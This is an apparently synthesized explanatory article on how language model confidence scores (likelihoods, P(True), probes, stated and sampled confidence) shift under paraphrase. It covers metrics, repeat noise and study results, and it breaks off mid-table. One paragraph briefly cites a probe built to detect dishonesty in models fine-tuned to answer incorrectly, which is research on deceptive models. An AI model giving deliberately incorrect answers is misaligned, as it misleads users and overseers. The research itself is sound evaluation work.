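# How much language model confidence changes when the same question is reworded

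## Confidence scores, rewordings and how a shift is measured

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces text by choosing one token after another. A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers treat as the model's probability that an answer or statement is correct. Applications use these scores to decide whether to show an answer or hold it for a person to check.

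A model's confidence score should depend on the claim, not the phrasing. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" have the same answer, so a model that gives that answer 80% confidence under the first wording should not give it 60% under the second. Studies since 2020 have reported shifts from about 0.05 to above 0.6, partly because they compute different scores, reword different things and summarize the differences with different statistics.

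### Ways of obtaining a score

Suppose that a model answers the Australian question with "Canberra". All numbers attached to this example are invented for illustration.

The most direct score is the sequence likelihood, the probability of the answer as a string of tokens. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, computed it as a product, where X is the question and Y an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

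$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If "Canberra" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.80 and 0.99, the product is 0.79. Longer answers tend to get lower products, whatever their merits, because more probabilities below 1 are multiplied together. To offset this, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which amounts to a geometric mean, here 0.89. Jiang and colleagues instead divide the product by the total probability of a list of candidate answers. With Sydney at 0.15 and Melbourne at 0.01, that gives 0.83. The three scores differ even though the token probabilities and the wording of the question are the same.

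To measure P(True), researchers show the model the question and its own answer in a second prompt, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the token "True". The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide that probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False" gives a score of 0.75. Other papers use the label differently. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, use it for any estimate that a given statement is true, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", whether or not the model produced the statement. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*,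 don't use token probabilities, and their "P(True)" is a number the model writes out in a second call.

P(I know), usually shortened to P(IK), is the predicted chance that the model will answer correctly, given only the question and no proposed answer. A value of 0.85 means a predicted 85% chance of a correct answer. Xia and colleagues obtain it from a single trained layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question. Mahaut and colleagues also obtain it by asking the model whether it knows the answer and recording the log-probability of "Yes".

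That trained layer is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. To score statements, Mahaut and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the 24th layer's activations for 54,000 sentences, half true and half false. Given "Canberra is the capital of Australia", such a probe might return 0.95. A probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed commercial models.

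Researchers can measure verbalized confidence using only the chat window. After the model answers, they ask it in a follow-up prompt for the probability that the answer is correct, and a script extracts the number, such as 0.9, from the reply. Matta and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, while Mahaut and colleagues used 1 to 10. In some of their tests, Xia and colleagues instead had the model choose from thirteen phrases, which they converted to numbers, such as 0.7 for "Likely" and 0.95 for "Almost Certain".

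Sampled confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree with a given answer. Matta and colleagues draw 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5 (temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of tokens) and group them by meaning before taking the share. If 12 answers are Canberra and four are Sydney, Canberra scores 0.75. With 16 answers, the score can change only in steps of one sixteenth. Meyer and colleagues draw three extra samples, so their score can take only four values.

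### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers score 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five score 0.6, and two of those are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar scores into groups, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and averages the gaps with weights for group size:

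$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. Matta and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root of the average, which gives 0.16 on the same data. They use 20 groups of equal width, while Meyer and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, and these choices can change the result.

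The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers by confidence. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the sum being averaged and a wrong answer adds 0.81. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225. Lower is better, as with ECE.

Discrimination is a separate property, the ability of the scores to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The six correct and four incorrect answers form 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the same score in 10 and the lower score in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71, compared with a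 chance level of 0.5. Mahaut and colleagues report a related measure, AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of answers above a threshold that are correct) against recall (the share of correct answers that are above the threshold). Its chance level is the proportion of correct answers, which was between 0.11 and 0.27 in their question-answering tests. An AUPRC of 0.4 can therefore be well above chance, although an AUROC of 0.4 is below it.

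If all ten answers instead get the same score of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, the ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues use this case to argue that calibration alone is too weak a test. A constant score also never shifts when a question is reworded, even though it is uninformative. A score can even have a good AUROC without taking the answer into account. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on the difficulty of each question reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

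These summary measures can also stay the same while individual scores change a great deal. For example, if two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and a new wording swaps them, ECE, Brier score and AUROC don't change, even though each question's score has shifted by 0.3. Detecting such shifts requires comparing scores question by question.

### What an experimenter can reword

Rewording a question may change the model's answer as well as its confidence score. If the model answers "Canberra" with a score of 0.75 under one wording and "Sydney" with a score of 0.75 under another, the prompt-level comparison of Matta and colleagues would register no shift, because it uses the highest score that any answer receives under each wording. A comparison that followed Canberra would register a drop of at least 0.5, since Canberra could score no more than 0.25 under the second wording.

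Researchers can also reword the elicitation prompt, which is the instruction around the question. They use one instruction to get the answer ("Answer the question as short as possible") and, for some scores, another to get the confidence. Xia and colleagues wrote ten versions of the answer instruction and seven of the confidence instruction, and tested the two sets separately. The confidence versions change the numerical scale, replace "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or request a phrase instead of a number. Meyer and colleagues reworded only the confidence prompt and kept 99 answers exactly as the model had first given them, so changed answers could not contribute to the shift in confidence. In one version, they requested the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one.

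A third kind of rewording changes the answer but keeps the question and instructions the same. Jiang and colleagues give an example from a reading-comprehension question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test. The model gave "devoted" a probability of 0.04 as a description of that person, and "dedicated" 0.94. Sequence likelihood is especially sensitive to this kind of rewording because it is the probability of particular words, and synonyms split the probability between them. P(IK) cannot change if it comes from a probe on the question's last token, because the model computes that token's activation before any answer exists.

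Multiple-choice questions can also be varied by reordering the options without changing any words. *RoParQ* (2025) separates the effect of option order from that of wording by presenting the original question and two paraphrases in eight random option orders each. A wording passes only if the model picks the right option in all eight orders, and a question is labelled as showing "inconsistent confidence" if one or two of its three wordings pass. This label is based on accuracy and doesn't use confidence scores.

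A study that varies several parts of a prompt has to cross them, testing each version of one part with each version of the others, to attribute a shift to any one part. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) combines 30 paraphrases of each question with four versions of the instruction, under several sampling settings. A researcher can then hold the instruction fixed and compare paraphrases, or hold the paraphrase fixed and compare instructions. Changing the question and the instruction only together would measure just their joint effect.

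### Checking that two wordings mean the same

A shift in confidence is a fault only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Most studies generate paraphrases with a language model, and these paraphrases can change the meaning. The paraphrases that Mahaut and colleagues print for "In what city was Louis Renault born?" include "In what metropolis did Louis Renault make his appearance?", which could be about a visit. Another asks only where he came into the world, so "France" would be a fair answer.

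Their automatic filter tests entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Canberra is in Australia", but not the reverse, so a one-way test would let through a paraphrase that had lost information. On average, about eight of the ten paraphrases per sentence remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates. The entailment model is a trained classifier and makes errors. Entailment is also defined for statements and applies less precisely to questions, since a classifier can treat two questions as equivalent even when they invite answers at different levels of detail.

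Some researchers instead ask a large language model to judge which answers mean the same. Xia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, then had two people and a newer model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of 200 judgments. Each reviewer approved at least 90% of the groupings, and all three agreed in approving 88%. Grouping errors directly affect sampled confidence. If a judge puts eight replies of "Canberra" in one group and four of "Canberra, ACT" in another, the score for the first group falls from 0.75 to 0.5 although the model's answers have not changed. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite an audit that found such grouping to be about 94% accurate on short factual questions.

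Manual checking catches oddities that both automatic methods miss, but it rarely covers every item. Mahaut and colleagues read 100 of their translated sentences and found the meaning preserved. A random sample of that size would miss a fault affecting 2% of all items about one time in eight. Reviewers who see two wordings side by side may also be too quick to agree that they match, even when someone who read only one would have understood it differently.

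The models' replies are a poor way to check whether the paraphrases kept the task the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts how many distinct answers appear as the number of paraphrases grows, and notes that an erratic pattern might mean the paraphrases changed the task. But an unstable model can also answer erratically when the paraphrases are perfect.

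### One shift, several figures

Suppose the original wording of the Australian question gives a score of 0.7, and two rewordings give 0.8 and 0.9. The common statistics for these scores are as follows.

| Measure | Value | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum gap between any two wordings | 0.20 | Matta and colleagues |
| Mean gap over all pairs of wordings | 0.13 | Matta and colleagues, for two wordings |
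| Mean absolute change from the original | 0.15 | Meyer and colleagues, for each rewording separately |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | Mahaut and colleagues; Matta and colleagues |
| One minus the standard deviation ("robustness") | 0.92 | Xia and colleagues |

The mean gap is the average of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, or about 0.13. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here that average is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, so the standard deviation is about 0.08. Some software divides by the number of scores minus one, which raises the result to 0.10. The choice of divisor matters most when few wordings remain after filtering. For two wordings with scores of 0 and 1, dividing by the number of scores gives a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by one less gives 0.71.

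These measures differ just as widely on real data. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, Matta and colleagues report a mean maximum gap of 0.625 in sampled confidence across paraphrases of the same fact, and a mean standard deviation of 0.207 for the same scores. Another drawback of the maximum gap is that adding paraphrases can raise it but never lower it, so a figure from six paraphrases will tend to exceed one from two, even for the same model on the same facts.

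Robustness is easy to read too generously because it looks like a percentage. Confidence scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5 (by the first formula), so robustness cannot fall below 0.5. Xia and colleagues give an example of this worst case, in which Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model answered a question about titanium under ten versions of the answer instruction. Its answers were equivalent, but it stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of the versions and 0.00 after the other five. If one question in ten behaved like that and the other nine did not move at all, the average standard deviation would be 0.05 and the robustness 0.95. A model with a standard deviation of 0.05 on every question would get the same robustness, but a user who relies on a confidence threshold would experience the two models very differently.

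Meyer and colleagues report two counts alongside the mean change because confidence scores can be used with a threshold. When they paraphrased the confidence prompt for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scores changed by 0.053 on average, 6.1% of them moved by 0.2 or more, and 4.0% crossed a threshold of 0.8. The last percentage depends on where the scores lie as well as how far they move. A change from 0.79 to 0.81 crosses the threshold, but a much larger change from 0.3 to 0.7 does not.

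*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares positions in a model's internal activation space instead of scores from 0 to 1. It adds openings such as "To be precise" to correct and incorrect answers. The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance between versions of one answer. This is evidence that such openings matter less than correctness, but the result can't be converted into a change in a confidence score.

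Models often express near-certainty, and a score close to 1 moves much less than a mid-scale score under the same disturbance. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62 but raises 0.98 only to 0.988. Matta and colleagues found that stated numbers and true/false probabilities clustered at the extremes, and they attribute the apparent stability of these scores under paraphrase to this clustering. Small shifts are therefore hard to interpret without checking the distribution of the scores and their AUROC.

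### Repeat noise

A confidence score may change even when the identical wording is submitted twice. A shift between wordings must be larger than this repeat noise before it can be attributed to the wording.

Sampled confidence varies by chance. If a model's long-run rate of answering "Canberra" is 75%, a score from 16 samples has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11, and two batches will differ by about 0.12 on average. Matta and colleagues attribute the shifts in their sampled scores to the independent sampling for each prompt. Stated numbers also vary by chance when the model samples its reply, so it may write 0.9 one time and 0.85 the next.

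Token probabilities can vary between identical runs, even though they involve no sampling. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order depends on which other requests it is processing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times alongside other prompts on four types of chip. They computed the standard deviation and range of each token's probability across the runs. About 90% of the tokens had a range below 0.0001, and only about 1% reached 0.05. However, most of the tokens had probabilities near zero, where a change in log-odds has little effect on the probability. The variation was substantial for probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. It grew with the number of prompts processed together and was about the same for models of 270 million and 12 billion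 parameters.

Those tests ran on single chips under the researchers' control. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that commercial services add variation because they may send successive requests to different machines. It reports that the log-probabilities OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the single-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. An experimenter who runs all the original wordings on Monday and all the paraphrases on Friday could therefore mistake a change in the service for an effect of wording. Interleaving the two sets reduces this risk.

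The size of the correction is easy to work out. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average scores that two wordings would give over many submissions, and let each single submission add independent noise with standard deviation σ. Then the expected squared difference between one score from each wording is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

If σ = 0.05 and wording has no effect, the typical difference is still 0.07. Noise inflates the maximum gap more. Ten submissions of the same wording, with normally distributed noise of that size, would show a gap of about 0.15 between the highest and lowest scores. A study that submits each wording once cannot separate the effect of wording from repeat noise. Meyer and colleagues report no resubmission of an identical confidence prompt, and the service they used to access Claude Sonnet 5 did not let them set the temperature, so an unknown part of the average change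 of 0.053 may be repeat noise.

A study can separate the effect of rewording from random variation by submitting every wording several times, including the original, and comparing the variation between wordings with the variation within each wording. Researchers have run this kind of repeat-query control on GPT models with forecasting questions. A study that draws many answers per paraphrase can split the total variance into these two parts directly.

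## Factual statements and questions reworded

Mahaut and colleagues ran an early systematic test of confidence under rewording in 2024. They compared five families of confidence score on eight open-weight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon (7 and 40 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Mixtral (46.7 billion). They used the instruction-tuned Mixtral to generate the paraphrases, about eight usable ones per input.

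In the first task, the score has to separate true statements from false ones. The statements came from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia facts, and each true statement ("Victor Hugo was born in France") had a false version with a different object ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). The test set had 13,600 statements. In the second task, the score has to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. This task used 2,800 short questions from PopQA, which asks for facts such as a person's occupation or birthplace.

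Four of the families apply to both tasks: a probe, the average log-probability of the input's tokens, the confidence the model states as a number, and the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the statement is true or whether the model knows the answer. Agreement among ten sampled answers works only for questions, because a statement has no answer to sample. With the original wordings, the probe performed best in almost every case. On PopQA, the other scores were mostly close to chance or below it, except with Falcon-40B-Instruct.

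### Steady rankings, unsteady scores

Mahaut and colleagues tested the methods by drawing one random paraphrase of every input, repeating the draw ten times, and computing the AUPRC of each resulting set without retraining the probes. The AUPRC varied little, by 5% to 10% according to the paper, and the largest standard deviation was 3 percentage points, for the probe on PopQA questions with Mistral-7B. They concluded that all the methods are robust to paraphrasing. This is weak evidence for the scores that were already near chance on PopQA, because their ranking ability could not fall much further.

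The results for single facts were quite different. For each T-REx statement, they took the standard deviation of the probe's score across its paraphrases. For many facts it was almost 0. For many others it was large, up to about 0.5, and for a few it was near 0.7. At 0.5, roughly half the wordings of a fact scored near 0 and the other half near 1. A value near 0.7 is possible only when just two wordings passed the filter and one scored about 0 and the other about 1. Falcon-7B-Instruct had the least stable scores and Mistral-7B the most stable.

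Mahaut and colleagues analyzed single facts using only the probe, which they chose because it had performed best, so the analysis gives no estimate for stated numbers or sampled answers. It also does not establish whether the instability comes from the language model or from the probe. They attribute it to the language model, whose record of a fact seems to depend on how a sentence words it. But they trained the probe on template sentences, some of them ungrammatical ("Michie Mee is a actress by profession"), and a small classifier can fail on unfamiliar phrasing even when the activations still contain the information it needs.

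Translation gave similarly mixed results. The probes, trained only on English, reached an AUPRC of 0.73 to 0.91 on French statements and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones, compared with roughly 0.87 to 0.96 on the English originals. Chance is 0.5. The ranking of facts was also more consistent across languages in the larger models. The rank correlation between English and Polish scores was 0.86 for Falcon-40B and 0.44 for Falcon-7B, and between English and French scores it was 0.90 and 0.79. A rank correlation doesn't reflect a change that lowers all scores together, and a separate test found that the scores differed between languages for every model. With thousands of statements, though, such a test can detect differences too small to matter in practice.

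### How both results can be true

Dataset-level measures miss swaps of confidence scores between questions, even though such swaps can involve most of a dataset. Suppose a model gives the same answers to 100 questions under two wordings, and 70 of the answers are correct. Under wording A, 50 answers get a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are correct. The other 50 get 0.5, and 25 of those are correct. Under wording B, 30 answers move from 0.5 to 0.9, and 30 others move from 0.9 to 0.5. In each group of 30, 25 answers are correct.

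| Score under A | Score under B | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 |

Wording B again gives 0.9 to 45 correct and 5 wrong answers, and 0.5 to 25 correct and 25 wrong answers. Calibration error, Brier score, AUROC and AUPRC depend only on how many correct and wrong answers have each score, so none of them changes between wordings. The calibration error stays at zero, the Brier score at 0.17 and the AUROC at 0.74. Yet 60 of the 100 scores moved by 0.4. An application that shows only answers scored 0.8 or higher would show 50 answers under either wording, with 90% of them correct, but only 20 questions would have their answers shown under both.

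The AUPRC test was also more likely to show stability because each of the ten sets was a random mixture of paraphrases. If one style of paraphrase badly damaged the scores, it would appear in about the same proportion in every set, and the sets would still give similar results. Comparing one style with another, such as direct questions with "Can you tell me...", would be a harder test.

Average accuracy can also stay about the same when individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models using deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They checked the paraphrases with a language model and an entailment filter, and human annotators agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a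 set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 16.9% both with the original wording and when each question was graded by its most common outcome across wordings, but the two outcomes differed for 23% of the questions. The possible outcomes were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

Even a confidence method with a formal guarantee can have this problem. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single score. It uses questions with known answers to choose the cutoff for including an answer, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, averaged over questions. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it on multiple-choice questions with six options.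 They set the cutoff on original questions and applied it to reworded ones. With the raw option probabilities of Qwen3-8B, the sets contained the right answer 91.4% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. But an average of 0.36 options entered or left the set when a question was reworded. If each affected set changed by one option, rewording would have changed the set for more than a third of the questions.

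A small classifier on the model's activations reduced the change to 0.20 options, before averaging over wordings. Rewording can also affect the average guarantee. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, coverage with raw probabilities was 89.0% on the original questions and 86.5% when only the test questions were reworded. The guarantee depends on the calibration and test questions coming from the same distribution, and rewording only one set breaks that assumption.

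### Confidence attached to meanings

The objection to such shifts goes deeper than inconvenience for someone who sets a threshold. Matta and colleagues argue that a score that depends on wording can't be a coherent probability at all. They group prompts with the same meaning into a class [x], and answers with the same meaning into a class [y]. Confidence is then a function of the classes:

$$c([x],[y]) = P\left(A_{[x]} = [y]\right)$$

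A is the correct answer to the question, which is fixed but uncertain to the model. Two paraphrases belong to the same class, so the model's confidence is by definition the same for both.

The justification for expecting the same score under both wordings is an old argument about betting. A model's score for the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia can be treated as the price at which it would buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the price is $0.60 under one wording and $0.80 under another, a trader can buy from the model at the lower price, sell back at the higher one, and keep $0.20 whatever the capital is. Matta and colleagues ask whether any single set of probabilities could have produced the scores, which is impossible if the scores change with the wording. They do not assume that language models have beliefs that correspond to these prices.

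Measuring confidence by sampling requires the extra assumption that the rate at which a model produces an answer equals its degree of belief in it. A shift between paraphrases could mean that the belief is incoherent, or only that wording affects what the model writes. For Matta and colleagues, the difference has little practical importance because the score can't be used as a coherent probability in either case. It matters more to anyone who wants to infer from the shifts that the model's knowledge is unstable.

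The main test used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and 1,500 facts from ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each fact through several sentence templates. Each fact appeared in two of these templates. Sampled confidence differed by 0.163 on average between the two wordings. The scores based on the model's own verdict (its stated numbers and true/false probabilities) looked far steadier, with a reported average gap of 0.025.

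That ranking reverses when the measures are judged by how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, sampled confidence had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for stated numbers and 0.596 for true/false probabilities. Scores stuck near certainty look stable but are uninformative, so a stability test also needs a check that scores change when they should. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) includes such a check. Its calibrated probabilities were mostly stable under ordinary paraphrase and moved in the expected direction when the evidence in the prompt changed. Reordering the same evidence also changed them, although it should not have.

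Matta and colleagues did not submit the same wording twice as a control, so it is uncertain how much of the 0.163 comes from wording. With 16 usable samples per wording, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 0.14. Wording therefore probably has some effect, but noise could account for much of the 0.163. The researchers also discarded refusals and unfinished replies, which leaves fewer samples for some facts and makes those scores noisier.

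As another check, they reduced the number of samples, which should widen the gap between wordings if noise causes it. Instead, the gap shrank from 0.508 with 16 samples to 0.438 with 4, and they conclude that the shifts come from the model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they compare the share of the most common answer, which can't fall below 1/4 with 4 samples but can fall to 1/16 with 16. The largest possible gap is therefore 0.75 with 4 samples and 0.94 with 16, and that difference alone could account for the trend.

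Repeat noise in stated confidence depends on the questions. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), models rated the same answers several times. The average standard deviation within a question ranged from 0.021 for Claude on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to 0.127 for Claude on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A control run on easy questions would therefore not be enough to measure a model's repeat noise on hard ones.

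### When the answer changes too

The requirement that confidence depend on meaning is easiest to apply when the claim being scored stays the same. Rewording a statement about Victor Hugo's birthplace doesn't change whether it is true, so the shifts in the probe's scores on T-REx statements can't reflect a change in truth. The requirement is harder to apply to questions, because a model may answer correctly under one wording and wrongly under another, and a user would want the wrong answer to get a lower score.

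*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates wrong answers that become right under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting from those that never do. On a typical question of the correctable kind, a Gemma model answered correctly under only 17% of 30 paraphrases, and a Llama model under 13%. A study with two wordings per question would miss most of these cases. The classification settled after about ten paraphrases, but even then, a question that a model always got wrong may have an untried wording that would produce the right answer.

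If a confidence score forecasts whether the given answer is correct, it should fall when rewording leads the model to a wrong answer, but if it measures the model's degree of belief about a fact, both the score and the answer should stay the same. Both standards are reasonable, and a model that changes its answer can meet the first while failing the second. An experimenter has to record whether the answer to each wording was correct, along with its confidence, to tell a faulty score from an accurate report of unstable knowledge. The average gap of 0.163 does not distinguish the two.

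### Probes under less ordinary wordings

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, examine whether the probe or the model is at fault, which the T-REx experiment left open. They altered true and false statements and trained new probes on the altered versions, so that each probe was tested on a style included in its training. If true and false statements were still hard to separate, the activations themselves had become less informative. They tested ten models, altering the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and an inverted word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").

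Separation of true from false statements got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens of a text low probability. For Llama 3.1 8B on simple true/false statements, the probes and P(True) all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and declined as perplexity rose, with P(True) declining fastest. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly. Negation barely worsened the main probe's performance. Translation lowered its AUROC even though perplexity did not rise, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

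These results are compatible with the steady AUPRC under paraphrase. Typos and inverted clauses depart further from normal English than a change from "What is George Rankin's occupation?" to "What is George Rankin's job?", and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unlikely in real use. They avoided ordinary paraphrases because it is hard to generate ones that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning. Their experiment shows that the model's activations can be a source of instability, at least for strange text, but not how much of the T-REx spread comes from them.

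More worryingly, a probe that scores almost perfectly on the original wording can fail under quite mild rewording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a linear classifier on TruthfulQA questions to detect dishonesty in models that had learned to give incorrect responses. Its AUROC was nearly 1 on the original wordings but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Swapping words lowered it about as much as restructuring the sentence. The target was an artificial behaviour, not factual confidence, so the figures don't carry over directly. By contrast, a correctness probe in *The Confidence Manifold* kept an AUROC of 0.926 on unseen questions when stock openings were added to the answers, but the questions themselves were not reworded.

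### Differences between models

Matta and colleagues also ran their wording test on nine other models, using 35 facts, each worded about six ways. The figures below are the average spread in confidence across the wordings of a fact.

| Model | Sampled confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
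| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.584 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.522 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.323 | 0.311 |

These figures can't be compared with the 0.163 from the main test, which used only two wordings per fact. The sample of 35 facts is also small. If the spread varied between facts with a standard deviation of 0.3, each average would have a standard error of about 0.05, enough to make the order of the middle models meaningless. Stated confidence was steadier than sampled confidence in the main test, but not reliably so here, since the two spread equally widely for LLaMA-3.3-70B.

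Matta and colleagues contradict themselves on model size. They write in one passage that smaller models are more sensitive to wording, but in the discussion they write that sensitivity grows with size within the Llama family. The sampled scores in the table support the second claim. This may not mean that larger models are worse, however. The two smallest Llama models gave no correct answers on SimpleQA, and a model whose samples rarely agree will have low confidence under every wording, so its confidence can't vary much between wordings.

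Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether larger models are more robust. Haller and colleagues found the sharpest decline in the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size. Xia and colleagues found that larger models stated their confidence more consistently when only the confidence instruction changed. The clearest benefit of size is in the answers themselves. In the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that rewording changed the outcome for 17.7% of grade-school mathematics problems at 0.6 billion parameters and for 4.1% at 32 billion.

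The results for reasoning are similar. Letting the Qwen 3 models write out a long chain of reasoning made their answers more accurate and more consistent, though many still changed. There is less evidence on confidence. When Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of LLaMA-3-8B, the model's calibration error fell by 22%, from 0.271 to 0.212, but the spread between wordings barely changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. This test used one small model and a one-line instruction, so it is weak evidence about models trained to reason. DeepSeek-R1-32B, the only model in the table that Matta and colleagues list as a chain-of-thought model, had a lower sampled spread than any other except the two smallest Llamas, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute this to reasoning.

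## Forecasting questions reworded

A model may answer a factual question differently under each wording, which makes a change in its confidence hard to judge. Yes-or-no questions about the future avoid this problem because the forecaster always gives the probability of "yes", so every rewording produces a probability for the same event. If those probabilities differ, they cannot all be right, and researchers can detect the inconsistency years before the outcome is known.

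### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested two OpenAI models, now several generations old, on reworded forecasting questions. They took 104 questions from the Autocast collection, had GPT-4 write three paraphrases of each, and removed faulty paraphrases by hand. The prompt included a worked example about China's carbon emissions and an instruction to weigh several views before stating a probability. The score for each question was the largest gap between any two of the model's four forecasts.

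At temperature 0, the mean gap was 0.21 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4. The gap exceeded 0.2 on 32 questions (30.8%) for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 (12.5%) for GPT-4. Both models tended to answer in multiples of 5%. This rounding can widen a gap by up to 0.05, which is too little to explain the large gaps. GPT-4's advantage may be slightly exaggerated because it wrote the paraphrases, and a model may handle its own phrasing more easily.

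Fluri and colleagues also ran the control that Matta and colleagues left out, asking the model the identical question four times and computing the largest gap in the same way. Only about 6% of these sets had a gap above 0.2, compared with about 30% of the paraphrased sets, so random variation between repeats accounted for less than 20% of the large gaps. Each forecast in both experiments was the median of three replies, which suppresses some of this variation, so someone who asks only once would see more of it.

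However, they show the control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. If GPT-4 also had a rate of 6%, noise would explain about half of its large gaps. GPT-4's noise may well have been lower, but without the control, we can't tell how much of its 12.5% came from noise and how much from wording.

They then tried to fix the problem with prompts. One told the model to restate the question in a short standard form and answer that version. If every paraphrase led to the same restatement, the forecasts should agree. Another told the model to write out the opposite question and consider both, to improve consistency between a question and its negation. The table gives the share of questions with a gap above 0.2, with the mean gap in brackets.

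| Prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5-turbo, temperature 0.5 | GPT-4, temperature 0 | GPT-4, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% (0.21) | 22.1% (0.16) | 12.5% (0.13) | 14.4% (0.13) |
| Restate the question first | 37.5% (0.26) | 18.3% (0.16) | 14.4% (0.13) | 14.4% (0.12) |
| Consider the opposite question | 41.3% (0.28) | 26.0% (0.18) | 17.3% (0.17) | 9.6% (0.13) |

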